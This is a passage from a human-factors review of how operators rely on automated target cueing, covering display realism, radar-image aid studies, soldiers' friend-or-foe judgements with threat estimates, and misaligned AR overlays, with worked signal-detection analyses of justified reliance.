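Designers had good reasons to want realism. In 1968 Stanley Roscoe, an aviation psychologist, set out the principle of pictorial realism, that a display should preserve the spatial layout of what it represents. Under his companion principle of the moving part, things on the display should move as they do in the world. Many aviation displays after the Second World War had been obscure and hard to use, and Smallman and St. John accept that Roscoe's principles improved them. They object to designers who apply the principles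 to every feature of a display, which they say Roscoe never intended.

Experiments by St. John and colleagues in 2001 support using realism more selectively. Participants saw simple block shapes either in perspective or as a set of flat views. They identified and mentally rotated the shapes faster and more accurately with the perspective view, but with the same blocks, they judged directions and distances between objects better with the flat views.

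The results were similar for a seven-by-nine-mile piece of terrain. Participants were faster with a perspective view when choosing the picture that showed what someone would see from a given point, or when deciding whether hills hid one place from another. They were more accurate with a flat contour map when judging which of two places was higher.

A more practical task required both skills. Participants had to place a chain of antennas across terrain while keeping them out of the enemy's sight. They did better with the flat map, even though understanding the shape of the land should have helped them find a route, probably because they spent most of their time on exact placement. When the experimenters offered three ready-made routes and asked which was most promising, participants were much faster with the perspective view. Showing both views side by side gave the best results, though the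 improvement was small.

These findings show that realism does not always make people worse at their jobs. A lifelike view of the terrain may help an operator find places where vehicles could hide, but the same view could be poor for locating a vehicle precisely.

Smallman and Cook tested people's expectations about terrain displays in *Naïve Realism* (2011). In two experiments, participants laid and judged concealed routes across terrain in several display formats, and said before and after which they thought best. They generally expected to need more realism than they did. A less detailed display revealed the broad layout they needed to hide a route. This is compatible with the advantage of perspective views for judging terrain, because a perspective view can omit surface detail.

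The experiments also tested whether experience corrects these expectations. People with high spatial ability adjusted their expectations just by doing the task, but those with low spatial ability did so only when they received explicit feedback on their performance. Misplaced faith in realism can therefore be corrected, but some operators could keep it for a long time if nobody tells them how well they are doing.

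Research on maps has likewise found that people do not always prefer the displays that work best for the task. In *The Cognitive Science of Visual-Spatial Displays*, Hegarty (2011) explains that extra detail can do harm when a striking but irrelevant feature draws attention and the viewer misses something important on the same screen. A subway map avoids this by distorting distances and showing clearly which stations connect. Hegarty adds that users need to know which features of a display suit their task, and that designers cannot assume they do.

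### From confidence in a picture to reliance on a cue

The Navy studies measured which displays people preferred, how much they expected the displays to help, and how well they performed. The studies did not measure trust in an automated target cue or give people wrong cues to accept or reject. They support the idea that a realistic display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. They did not test whether that confidence would make people rely more on a cue, and there are reasons to expect that it would make them rely on it less.

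Lee and See report that people with more confidence in their abilities tend to rely less on automation. The first CHEX study fits this pattern, since participants who overrated their eyesight also underrated software that would have helped them. By the same logic, naive realism might cause disuse of the aid if a drone operator with a lifelike picture ignored good cues, assuming that a truck would be obvious if it were there.

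The theory could still predict over-reliance if overconfidence affects how people check cues. An operator looking at a murky radar image knows that a glance proves little. With sharp video, the same operator might glance inside the box, see a brown shape under netting and feel sure it is a truck when it is a hay bale. But overconfidence in a glance would also lead the operator to reject correct cues whenever the truck was not obvious. It would specifically lead operators to accept wrong cues only if the box also made ambiguous shapes look more like trucks.

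Target cueing also differs from the Navy tasks in what realism adds. The naval displays drew ships and aircraft from data the system already had. Replacing a model aircraft with a symbol need not lose any of that information and can make it easier to use. Hegarty notes that such differences in format can greatly affect performance. With a drone's video, however, the operator uses the picture itself as evidence. A designer who simplifies it may remove details the operator needs to judge whether the box is right, such as the line of the cab that would have confirmed it or the loose straw that would have shown it was wrong.

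An experiment could test the link by first asking people how many wrong cues they expect to catch in plain terrain and in detailed terrain. If they expected to catch more in the detailed terrain but caught fewer, that would be evidence of naive realism about cues.

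## Radar-image studies: what degraded pictures do to compliance

A vehicle in a synthetic aperture radar image may appear as only a few bright spots, so there is little realism to inspire misplaced trust. Radar studies are better suited to testing the rival idea, that people depend on an aid more when they can see less for themselves. In Spain's dissertation, noisier images slightly lowered people's trust in the aid but led them to report targets more often.

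### Lower trust and more reported targets

Spain had 115 students play military analysts searching simulated radar images for enemy vehicles and soldiers. Enemy objects faced left and friendly ones faced right. Each picture appeared for one second. On three-quarters of the trials, the aid then displayed a message that a target could be present, with a confidence rating of 75%, 50% or 25%. The ratings were accurate, so 75% of the pictures rated 75% held a target, and likewise for the other two. Participants answered "target" or "no target", rated their trust in the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and then learned whether they were right. They gained a point for each correct answer and lost one for each error.

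Spain excluded nine people who gave the same answer every time, which left 80 with the aid and 26 in a control group without it. Half of the 80 read that the aid was an expert system from a top military research firm, already in use in the Middle East. The other half read that it was a novice system from a small technical college, with relatively ineffective algorithms. The two aids performed identically.

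To vary image quality, Spain added random pixel noise in Photoshop at settings of 100% and 200%, so even the "high quality" pictures were noisy. Participants saw 96 pictures at each level, and the aid was equally accurate at both. The main results for people with the aid were:

| Measure | Less noise | More noise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trust in the diagnosis (1–5) | 2.78 | 2.63 |
| "Target" answers, expert aid 75% confident | 73% | 82% |
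| "Target" answers, expert aid 50% confident | 51% | 64% |
| "Target" answers, expert aid 25% confident | 37% | 41% |
| d′, aid 75% confident | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| d′, aid 50% confident | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| d′, aid 25% confident | 0.79 | −0.10 |
| Response bias, c | −0.01 | −0.18 |
| False-alarm rate | 42% | 55% |

(A summary table in the dissertation gives different values for "target" answers and bias on the noisier pictures, but they conflict with its text and figures.)

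The d′ values on the noisier pictures were close to zero, so participants could hardly see the targets. Spain notes that sensitivity on these pictures rose with the aid's confidence, but only from −0.10 to 0.06, which has little practical meaning. Also, d′ at a single confidence rating cannot measure what the rating contributes, because every picture in that set has the same rating.

The drop in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.002) but small, at 0.15 points on a five-point scale. But in the longer questionnaires that participants filled in after each session, image quality affected neither their overall trust in the aid nor their estimates of its reliability.

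The rise in "target" answers is harder to interpret. The aid never indicated that a target was absent, so Spain counted every "target" answer as compliance, including some that people would have given without the aid. False alarms rose from 40% to 54% across all participants, about as much as among people with the aid, so noise seems to have made the control group report more false targets too. Random bright pixels may look like parts of vehicles. Much of the apparent increase in compliance could therefore be a general tendency to see targets in noise.

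The change in people's response bias (c) when the aid's confidence changed is a better measure of its influence. With the expert aid, raising confidence from 25% to 75% moved c from 0.24 to −0.49 on the clearer pictures, a shift of 0.73. On the noisier pictures, c moved from 0.21 to −0.75, a shift of 0.96, which is about a third larger. Spain found no significant interaction between image quality and confidence with the novice aid, which suggests that reputation also matters more when the picture is poor. The evidence is fairly modest, because the three-way interaction between image quality, confidence and expertise had a p-value of 0.026 for "target" answers in an experiment with many tests, and the corresponding interaction for trust was not significant.

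Reliance also changed over time, but only on the clearer pictures. When the aid's confidence was 75%, "target" answers fell from 75% in the second part of the task to 63% in the third, and trust also fell. Spain explains this in the same way as Maltz and Shinar's results, arguing that people noticed the aid's errors more easily when they could see the picture clearly. This time, trust ratings supported the explanation. But participants received feedback after every picture, so they could learn of the aid's errors in the noisy condition too. Seeing an error for oneself may reduce trust and reliance more than learning of it from feedback.

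### Why "over-compliance" was mostly under-use

Spain compared people's answers with what the dissertation calls optimal compliance, which means answering "target" at a rate equal to the aid's confidence rating. When the expert aid gave a 75% confidence rating on the noisier pictures, people answered "target" 82% of the time, so they over-complied by that standard.

Matching the rating does not maximise the score, however. Suppose a participant cannot see anything useful and the aid is 75% confident. Answering "target" every time is right on 75% of those pictures. Answering "target" on a random 75% of them is right only

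0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

of the time. With pictures as noisy as Spain's, people should have answered "target" whenever the aid was 75% confident and "no target" whenever it was 25% confident. An 82% rate of "target" answers in the first case was too low. The 41% rate in the second case was too high by any standard, and it is the clearest instance of costly over-compliance in the experiment. At 50% confidence, the rate made no difference to a person who could not see the target.

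On the noisier pictures, participants scored lower on average than they could have expected to by ignoring the pictures and following the aid. Each session had 24 pictures at each confidence rating and 24 without a message, half of which held targets. Someone who never looked at the pictures, followed the 75% and 25% ratings in this way and guessed on the rest would expect 18 + 18 + 12 + 12 = 60 correct answers out of 96, for a score of 124 after starting from 100 points. Participants averaged 109 on the noisier pictures and 127 on the clearer ones.

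Even on the clearer pictures, they should have let the aid settle many more of their answers. In the standard signal detection model, the best criterion when errors are equally costly is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] ÷ d′

where p is the probability of a target before the person looks. With p = 0.75 and a d′ of 0.45, the best c is about −2.4, which means answering "target" on about 99% of pictures. The participants did so on 71%. With p = 0.25 and a d′ of 0.79, they should have answered "target" on about 7% of pictures, but did so on 33%.

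People may have misread the aid's confidence ratings. Many told Spain that they relied on the aid only when it was 75% confident, because they thought it was wrong at 50% and 25%. But a 25% rating was useful evidence that no target was there. The wording probably didn't help, since the message was that a target "could be present" even when the rating meant that one probably wasn't. The wording also makes the trust ratings ambiguous, because someone who understood the 25% rating might still have given low trust to a message about a possible target.

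Participants relied more on an aid described as an expert than on one described as a novice, although the aids themselves did not differ. They had reason to believe the descriptions, and they answered "target" 58% of the time with the expert aid and 52% with the novice aid. They also made more false alarms with the expert aid.

### Boxes that raised confidence but not accuracy

Spain's aid gave its advice after the picture had disappeared and did not mark a location, so participants could not look again at a suspected target. An Air Force study by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, came closer to ordinary target cueing. It used real radar images from flights over a test range in Florida. Every image contained a Scud missile launcher, a similar-looking truck and a communications van. Twelve observers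 had to click on the launcher and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. None had used radar operationally, although nine had taken part in earlier radar studies.

Each observer saw 180 images both with and without four cue boxes. The boxes marked the regions that a detection algorithm had scored highest. In a third of the images, all four boxes were on the background. In another third, two boxes were on the launcher and the truck, and in the rest, three boxes were on the three vehicles.

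Observers found the launcher 79% of the time both with and without the boxes. The boxes didn't make them faster overall, but raised their average confidence from 4.1 to 4.4. Confidence rose most at the most cluttered site, where small pines and bushes surrounded the vehicles. It went from 3.1 to 3.8 there, while accuracy was 62% with the boxes and 63% without.

See and colleagues regard the extra confidence as a benefit, because operators have to keep making decisions in difficult conditions. It could also be harmful. An operator who feels surer without being more accurate may stop searching sooner or skip a second look. At the cluttered site, confidence followed the boxes more closely than it followed accuracy:

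| Boxes at the most cluttered site | Correct | Confidence (1–6) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No boxes shown | 63% | 3.1 |
| All four on background | 51% | 2.5 |
| On the launcher and truck, two on background | 53% | 4.3 |
| On all three vehicles, one on background | 82% | 4.6 |

Observers were right about half the time in both the second and third rows, but they were much more confident in the third. The boxes in that row had narrowed the choice to two plausible vehicles, which seems to have made observers feel they had found the right one.

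See and colleagues also conclude that people did worse with four false boxes than with no boxes, since accuracy across all sites was 71% with the false boxes and 79% without any. This conclusion is uncertain because the 79% is an average for all 180 images, and the comparison needed unaided accuracy on only the images that received four false boxes. The algorithm's output determined which images fell into each group, and images that defeat the algorithm may also be hard for people. At the open site, observers were right 100% of the time when every box was false and 86% of the time when all three vehicles had boxes, which suggests that the groups differed in difficulty. Since overall accuracy was the same with and without boxes, the cues may have had little effect on accuracy in any group.

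The boxes contained the launcher in only two-thirds of the images, so an observer who always chose a boxed object could have been right at most 67% of the time. Observers were right 79% of the time, so they were evidently searching outside the boxes as well.

See and colleagues describe a 1991 Navy study by Adams in which people identified ships in infrared images with the help of a recognizer that was 60% or 90% accurate. The images had three levels of distortion. The recognizer helped most when it was 90% accurate and the images were highly distorted.

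### Professional analysts and reliable designations

In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (2007), Setter, Marciano and colleagues studied 12 radar-image analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Each image held 10 to 18 objects, some of them targets, and red rectangles marked the objects that a simulated recognizer had identified as targets. The experimenters set cue reliability at 80%, 50% or 33% and told the analysts which level to expect. They measured the effect of the rectangles by comparing each set of images with mirror images that had none.

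| Cue reliability | Hits without cues | Hits with cues | False alarms without cues | False alarms with cues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 57.6% | 71.0% | 17.7% | 27.3% |
| 50% | 69.1% | 68.6% | 23.6% | 23.3% |
| 33% | 65.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 20.8% |

With the most reliable cues (80%), analysts found more targets but also marked more distractors. With the least reliable cues (33%), both rates fell. I calculated c from these average rates. It fell from about 0.37 to 0.03 with the 80% cues, which means analysts became readier to report a target, and rose from about 0.12 to 0.38 with the 33% cues, which means they became more cautious.

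Setter and colleagues conclude that reliability changed the analysts' criterion but not their ability to identify targets. Their test supports a narrower claim, that the change in d′ did not differ significantly between reliability levels. Cues that helped equally at every level would give the same result. Average d′ was higher with cues at 80% and 33% reliability and slightly lower at 50%. A study of 12 analysts could not easily distinguish a modest benefit from none.

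The totals also combine objects with and without rectangles. The extra false alarms at 80% could be distractors that the recognizer had marked, which would mean that analysts followed wrong cues. They could also be unmarked distractors, if reliable cues made analysts less strict about everything. The drop in hits at 33% suggests that a poor aid can be worse than none, because analysts knew how unreliable the rectangles were and could have matched their unaided performance by ignoring them.

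These results show that professionals as well as students shift their criterion in response to an aid. Setter and colleagues suggest using this shift by giving each object its own confidence rating. Analysts would then be readier to accept the objects most likely to be targets, and could find more targets without a matching rise in false alarms. The experimenters did not vary image quality, so the results don't show whether analysts depend on cues more when the picture is poor.

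Spain's data give some support to this suggestion. False-alarm rates were 36%, 48% and 63% when the aid showed 25%, 50% and 75% confidence, and Spain lists this increase as a drawback of showing confidence. But each session had 18 non-target pictures at 25% confidence and only 6 at 75%. Compared with a constant rate of 48%, the 63% rate added about one false alarm per session and the 36% rate removed about two. The false-alarm rate was higher where there were fewer non-target pictures, as it should be when people use an informative aid.

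### How much reliance is justified

Whether an operator should follow an aid when the picture is poor depends on how good the aid's evidence is compared with what the operator can see. Entin, MacMillan and Serfaty (1994), in *Human fusion of image and numeric information in machine-aided target recognition*, used a Bayesian model of this decision, in which a person weights the image and a numerical score by how well each separates targets from non-targets. If noise degrades the image but not the score, the score should count for more. They fitted a modified version of the model to people's detection rates and found that operators did not adjust their reliance on the score appropriately as the relative quality of the two sources changed.

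A simple case shows how large the adjustment should be. Suppose that targets are present half the time, and that the aid and the operator each answer "target" or "no target". Let a be the aid's accuracy and h the operator's unaided accuracy. Assume that each is as likely to miss a target as to report a false one, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probabilities of the two kinds of disagreement are

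aid right, operator wrong: a(1 − h)

aid wrong, operator right: (1 − a)h

Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the aid is right when they disagree:

[a/(1 − a)] ÷ [h/(1 − h)]

With an aid that is 75% accurate, a/(1 − a) is 3. If the operator is 90% accurate on clear pictures, h/(1 − h) is 9. The odds that the aid is right when the two disagree are then 1 to 3, or 25%, so the operator should usually overrule it. If noise cuts the operator's accuracy to 60%, h/(1 − h) falls to 1.5, and the odds rise to 2 to 1, or 67%.

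On noisy pictures, an operator who switched from overruling the aid to following it would be right 75% of the time instead of 60%, but would also follow all of the aid's errors. On clear pictures, an operator who relied only on their own eyes would agree with 10% of the aid's errors, by making the same mistakes. Agreement with wrong advice would therefore rise from 10% on clear pictures to 100% on noisy ones, even though the operator had switched to the better policy.

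The errors of an aid and an operator may not be independent, since both may mistake the same patch of clutter for a vehicle. When they disagree, the more accurate of the two is still more likely to be right. If the aid is right with probability a, the operator with probability h, and both with probability b, the odds that the aid is right rather than the operator in a disagreement are (a − b) to (h − b), however their errors are related. Shared errors do make agreement weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

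Real operators can also judge each target individually instead of relying on an average. Even in a noisy set, some targets will be easy to see, and an operator who clearly sees one should not give it up because the aid disagrees. The best policy is usually to follow the aid when unsure and overrule it when the evidence is strong. But feeling unsure is an imperfect guide, because lower confidence justifies more reliance only if the operator's accuracy has fallen too. *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998) reports that ten operators working without an aid were slower and less confident with coarser images. Distance, like noise, can reduce accuracy, as when soldiers judge whether far-off figures are friends or enemies.

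The answer can also depend on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a target is twice as bad as a false alarm, an operator should report a target whenever the odds that one is present are better than 1 to 2. That can mean accepting an aid's "target" message even when the message is more likely wrong than right.

### When the aid sees poorly too

Outside the laboratory, a poor image may reduce the aid's accuracy as well as the operator's. In *Impact of SAR image quality on recognition*, Montagnino, Carlson and Frankot (2005) degraded a public set of radar images in controlled ways and reported how recognition performance varied with image quality.

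This can reverse the earlier conclusion. Suppose that the poor image that cuts the operator's accuracy to 60% also cuts the aid's to 55%. The odds that the aid is right in a disagreement are then

(0.55/0.45) ÷ (0.60/0.40) = 0.81

so it is right only 45% of the time. An operator who still treats it as 75% accurate will overrule their own judgment too often. Each decision would have been reasonable if the aid had kept its usual accuracy, which makes the mistake difficult to notice.

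People cannot reliably judge by looking at a degraded picture how much the aid's performance has dropped, because the software may still be able to use an image that looks hopeless to an operator or may fail on one that looks fine. Taylor, Brown and Irvine (2023), in *Quantifying image quality effects on automatic target detection in SAR imagery*, degraded radar images in measured steps and found that interpretability differed between a machine-learning detector and human viewers. Snorrason, Young and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting the effectiveness of SAR imagery for target detection*, produced separate equations for predicting human ratings of an image and the performance of automated detection.

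More compliance on poor images is sensible when the aid is more accurate than the operator on them, but it becomes over-reliance when operators defer to an aid that has lost more accuracy than they realise. In Spain's experiment, relying more on the aid's ratings would have been justified on the noisy pictures. The aid was right 75% of the time if its 75% and 25% ratings are read as "target" and "no target", while participants alone could do little better than guess. An operator in the field could not judge from a general reliability figure whether the same is true. They would need to know how often the aid is right in similar haze or clutter, and how often they are right without it.

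## Soldiers judging friend or enemy: distant targets and an uncertain aid

A sentry watching someone walk towards a checkpoint can usually see that a person is there, but it is harder to tell whether the uniform is friendly, especially at a distance. Distance is useful for the realism question because the sentry has less evidence about a far-off uniform, while the scene stays just as lifelike. US Army researchers varied distance in two virtual-reality experiments with serving soldiers. They concluded from the second that soldiers trusted an aid more when the target was far away.

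### A box that marks people without identifying them

In the first experiment, reported in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, Gardony, Okano and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 40 soldiers. On each trial, a figure in camouflage appeared about 50 or 100 metres away and walked towards the soldier, who either shot it as an enemy or let it pass as a friend. Some uniforms had only the friendly or only the enemy pattern. The researchers made others ambiguous by blending the two, with 65% or 51% of one pattern. Soldiers also had to report civilians who appeared in nearby windows.

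They did the task with no aid, with a yellow box around the figure, and with a soft yellow glow around it. The simulated software also wrongly marked about a third of the civilians in the street.

Soldiers misjudged 6.6% of the figures in unmixed uniforms, 12.2% at the 65% blend, and 50%, the rate expected from guessing, at the 51% blend. Neither the box nor the glow changed the overall error rate, which is unsurprising because neither showed whether the figure was a friend. Soldiers with the box let the figure come slightly closer before answering (25 metres, against 27.7 without an aid). There was no clear sign that the box made them miss the civilians in the windows.

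Starting distance could not matter much here because soldiers were free to wait before deciding. They judged unmixed uniforms at an average of 33 metres, much closer than even the shorter starting distance.

### Adding a threat estimate

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, encouraged soldiers to hurry by awarding points and occasionally ending a trial early when an enemy figure opened fire. The figures now started 50 or 75 metres away. Average response time fell from 15.7 seconds in the earlier experiment to 3.3 seconds. The error rate for unmixed uniforms was now about 27%, probably in large part because soldiers were hurrying. Thirty-six soldiers took part, and the researchers analysed data from 29, excluding those who felt unwell, did very badly or were drowsy.

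In one block of trials, every soldier saw only the box. In another block, a bar above the box showed the software's threat estimate, from empty for a certain friend to full for a certain enemy. In a third, a row of ten dots showed the same estimate. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate and more certain as the figure approached.

Gardony and colleagues had predicted that the threat estimates would improve accuracy, and that the dots would work best. They found little evidence that the display affected overall error. A difference appeared only when they divided the results for unmixed uniforms by starting distance and by the soldier's answer:

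| Display | Wrong "enemy" answers, near | Wrong "friendly" answers, near | Wrong "enemy" answers, far | Wrong "friendly" answers, far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Box alone | 10% | 34% | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 10% | 27% | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 5% | 28% | 33% | 37% |

The percentages are model estimates of how often each answer was wrong. With the box alone, soldiers were wrong much less often when they answered "enemy" than when they answered "friendly". Gardony and colleagues call this a conservative bias and attribute it to military training in avoiding friendly fire. The bias persisted at the near start with all three displays, but at the far start it disappeared when soldiers had a threat estimate. The researchers infer that soldiers relied on what they saw when the uniform was clearly visible, but when it wasn't, they trusted the aid enough to drop their usual caution.

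### Did soldiers rely on the aid more at a distance?

The aid was least accurate when the figure was far away, which allows another explanation. Soldiers may have relied on it equally at both distances and made more mistakes at the far one because the aid's advice was worse there.

The published percentages can show whether this is plausible. Let x be the proportion of "enemy" answers that are wrong, y the proportion of "friendly" answers that are wrong, and e the proportion of all answers that are "enemy". If half the figures are enemies, as in the 2022 design, then

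e(1 − x) + (1 − e)y = 0.5

e = (0.5 − y) / (1 − x − y)

For far figures with the box alone, e is 0.12/0.44, or 27%. It rises to 50% with the bar and 43% with the dots. Combining the two kinds of error gives an overall error rate for each display:

| Display | Overall error, near | Overall error, far |
|---|---:|---:|
| Box alone | 27% | 33% |
| Box and bar | 21% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 20% | 35% |

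On these figures, the threat estimates helped soldiers judge near targets but hindered them with far ones, which could be why the estimates made little difference overall.

Suppose soldiers copy the threat estimate on 30% of trials at both distances, and otherwise judge as they did with the box alone. Suppose also that the estimate is right 90% of the time for near figures and 55% of the time for far ones. Then 10% of "enemy" answers and 28% of "friendly" answers would be wrong at the near start, and 30% and 40% at the far start. These error rates are close to the published results, even though reliance is the same at both distances. The two accuracy figures are invented, and Gardony and colleagues do not report the real ones. Their results could therefore arise whether reliance rises with distance or stays the same.

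If the second explanation is right, the soldiers' mistake was not reducing their reliance on the aid when it became less accurate. Under the previous section's rule for justified reliance, a uniform's distance is a reason to follow an aid only if the aid is still more accurate than the soldier. In the example, the aid is right 55% of the time at the far starting distance, while soldiers alone are right 67% of the time.

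If people rely more on an aid when they see less, soldiers should have relied on it most for the 51% blends, the most ambiguous uniforms, which gave them almost no basis for telling friend from enemy. Yet they misjudged 48% of these figures, averaged over the three displays. Either they made little use of the threat estimate or it contained little useful information about these uniforms. Gardony and colleagues do not report whether the estimate's accuracy depended on the blend, so we cannot tell which explanation is right.

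Distraction is another possible cause. Soldiers decided in about three seconds, and a bar that kept changing above a small figure may have drawn their eyes from the uniform. The researchers tracked eye movements, but they used the data to exclude drowsy or inattentive participants and did not report how long soldiers looked at the bar or dots.

### Weak points in the evidence for trust

Gardony and colleagues inferred soldiers' trust in the aid from the loss of the cautious habit, rather than asking soldiers how much they trusted it. But that habit is unstable. In the 2022 study, soldiers answered "enemy" 58% of the time overall and tended to mistake friends for enemies when uniforms were ambiguous. They tended to mistake enemies for friends only when uniforms were unmixed.

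Trust and response bias can also change independently. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System on Trust and Reliance Behavior* describes an underwater mine-detection experiment in which researchers changed an aid's false-alarm rate partway through and told only one group. Informed participants trusted the aid more, but their response bias hardly changed. Uninformed participants' bias seemed to follow the aid's. Inferring trust from the shift in bias would therefore have identified the wrong group as more trusting.

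The statistical evidence is also thin. For far figures with the box alone, the gap between the two error rates was 19 percentage points, but its 95% interval ran from 36 points in the cautious direction to 1 point in the other. With the bar, the gap was zero, and the interval extended about 20 points either way. Gardony and colleagues conclude that the bar removed the bias, but they do not report a direct test of the difference between the two gaps. A rough calculation from their intervals, treating the two estimates as independent, gives a difference of 19 points, with an interval from about −8 to 46. If the blocks had 24 trials, as in 2022, each soldier judged only four far figures in unmixed uniforms with each display.

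One of the key results also has a printing error. The 39% error rate for "enemy" answers with the bar is outside its published interval of 1% to 22%. The interval is probably the mistake, because the same one appears beside the estimate for near figures with the box alone. The 39% figure is also consistent with the printed gap of zero and with the overall error rate of 27% for unmixed uniforms, which would be about 24% if the true figure were near 10%.

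A coding error added a variable delay of about a second to response times for far figures but not for near ones, so the researchers dropped their analysis of response times. The error should have affected all three displays, so it does not easily explain why the bar and dots differed from the box. But it makes near and far trials harder to compare, and without the response times the researchers could not check whether soldiers hurried or hesitated when the estimate was uncertain.

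### Darkened goggles at the same distances

An older experiment, reported in Kogler's *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry* (2003), tested the same idea more directly. Twelve military police officers fired live ammunition at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. Each run had ten enemy targets and five friendly ones, and the two kinds had different camouflage. The shooters wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, so Kogler could make the targets harder to see without changing their distance or the aid's accuracy.

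The aid was a simulated version of a system that sends a coded signal to the target and checks for a reply. When a shooter pressed a switch, a headset played either "friend" or "unknown". One version recognised all five friendly targets, while the other recognised three and returned "unknown" for two. Both returned "unknown" for every enemy. Shooters knew which version they had.

After each run, shooters rated how much they had relied on their eyes and how much on the aid. On average, they gave their eyes just over half the weight with the clearest goggles, 38% with the middle ones and 18% with the darkest. This is fairly good evidence that people rely more on an aid when they see less, although the ratings are 12 people's judgements of their own behaviour.

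Without the aid, participants shot at 20 of 60 friendly targets with the clearest goggles, 22 with the middle ones and 41 with the darkest. They rated their reliance on the aid noticeably higher with the middle goggles than with the clearest, even though they made barely more of these errors without it. They may have been responding to how hard it felt to see rather than to how much accuracy they had lost.

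Whether they relied on the aid too much is a separate question. Kogler interprets the friendly fire with the 60% version as misuse of automation, because participants shot at more friends as their goggles got darker. But they also did so without an aid. The fairest comparison is between the friends that the aid failed to recognise and friends in the runs without an aid:

| Light through goggles | Friends shot at, no aid | Unrecognised friends shot at, 60% version |
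|---|---:|---:|
| 75% | 33% | 38% |
| 10% | 37% | 50% |
| 2% | 68% | 71% |

The last column is based on the assumption that shooters never fired at a target after hearing "friend". The data fit this assumption, since nobody shot at more than two friends in a run with the 60% version, or at any with the fully reliable one. If it holds, an "unknown" made people only slightly more likely to shoot at a friend than they would have been without the aid. With the darkest goggles, most of these mistakes would probably have happened without the aid too.

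With the darkest goggles, the 60% version still reduced the total number of friends shot at from 41 to 17, so relying on it heavily was sensible. Some of its value came from making only one kind of error. Its "friend" answers were always right, but when it answered "unknown", the target was a friend in two cases out of twelve.

In another experiment, reported in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, 28 soldiers searched a virtual scene by day and by night. The aid improved detection most at night, but as with the detailed terrain in the Illinois experiment, that alone does not show that soldiers relied on it more. The aid was also more likely to mark enemies in some conditions and friends in others. Soldiers' readiness to call a marked figure an enemy changed with this bias, but less than it ideally should have.

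None of these soldiers could kill a real person by mistake, and higher stakes may change how people treat an aid. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, which tested a replica of a military targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They tended to be averse to the system's recommendations, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. They were deciding on strikes rather than searching a picture, but the result is a reason not to assume that soldiers who follow an aid in a points game would follow it as readily in combat.

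### Distance and realism

A figure 1.8 metres tall takes up about 2.1° of a soldier's view at 50 metres and 1.4° at 75. The headset from the 2022 experiment shows 70 pixels per degree, so the figure is about 144 pixels tall at 50 metres and 96 at 75. At the longer distance the uniform covers less than half as many pixels in total, but the street, the light and the way the figure walks are just as realistic.

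If people trust cues because a scene looks real, moving the target farther away should make little difference. Greater reliance on the aid for distant targets would therefore support the view that people follow an aid when they cannot check it. It would not show that they would also follow it for a near target on a crude display. A grainy or flickering picture can make the equipment seem poor, and a user might reasonably suspect that the software is working from the same bad image. A distant target gives a soldier no such reason to doubt the equipment.

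When a target is distant, the soldier can also wait instead of following or overruling the aid. As the target approaches, the uniform becomes easier to see, and in Gardony and colleagues' second experiment the threat estimate also improved. Waiting helps less when the difficulty comes from the display.

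## Augmented-reality headsets: degraded overlays and wrong cues

A mark in a headset's display may appear beside the person it should be on, jitter, lag behind or look too faint. Each fault makes the mark look less like part of the scene, and so less realistic in the third sense given in the first section. If people trust a mark partly because it seems to be part of the scene, these faults should make them trust it less.

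Bruder and colleagues tested this most directly, in six experiments with 20 participants each. Each experiment varied one fault: the display's field of view (how much of the user's view the headset can draw on), its contrast, the accuracy of head tracking, the precision of head tracking, network delays, or network dropouts. Ratings of trust and reliance often changed in response to differences too small to affect performance. Participants tended to overestimate or underestimate how trustworthy the system was, and their performance improved more when their trust was well calibrated.

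Those findings come from a conference abstract that gives no figures. Two full papers from the same group cover tracking and network faults.

### Four levels of reliance

Participants stood in a small room with a desert landscape projected on all four walls. Groups of simulated people surrounded them ten metres away, some with red armbands and others with blue. A see-through headset drew a red diamond above each person with a red armband. Participants had to turn full circle and select everyone with a red armband and nobody with a blue one, as quickly and accurately as they could.

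They could have done this by looking at the diamonds, the armbands or both. But the researchers told them which to use, and defined four levels of reliance on augmented reality (AR):

- AR-Only: select the person under the diamond and ignore the armbands.
- AR-First: find a diamond, then check the armband.
- Real-First: find a red armband, then check the diamond.
- Real-Only: go by the armbands and ignore the diamonds.

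Telling participants how much to rely on the overlay shows how much each level of reliance harms performance as the overlay gets worse. But it can't show whether a poor overlay makes people rely on it less, because participants did as they were told. The only evidence on that question is their questionnaire answers.

### Diamonds in the wrong place

*Investigating the relationships between user behaviors and tracking factors on task performance* (Gottsacker, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 18 people. Each group in the desert had three seated figures, one of them on the red team. In one experiment, the overlaid diamonds were shifted 0°, 1° or 2° sideways from their correct positions. In the other, they jittered at random within the same limits.

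At ten metres, a 1° shift moves a diamond about 17 centimetres, which leaves it roughly above the right head. A 2° shift moves it about 35 centimetres and can bring it close to a neighbour's. Consistent with this, when participants relied only on the diamonds, they made significantly more mistakes at 2° than at 0° or 1°, but the difference between 0° and 1° was not significant. When they used the armbands at all, the shift made no significant difference.

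Trust fell with each increase in misalignment, including the first, from 0° to 1° (p < 0.001 for every comparison). That first increase clearly fits the pattern in the abstract, since it lowered trust without a detectable rise in errors. One degree of misalignment may still have done some harm. At 1°, but not at 0°, people who relied only on the diamonds made significantly more errors than people using the other procedures, and 18 participants are too few to rule out a small effect.

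Gottsacker and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier study by Livingston and colleagues. Participants said that jitter hurt their performance more than any other alignment error, but their results did not bear this out. Jitter is hard to ignore, and people may judge a display by how much its faults bother them.

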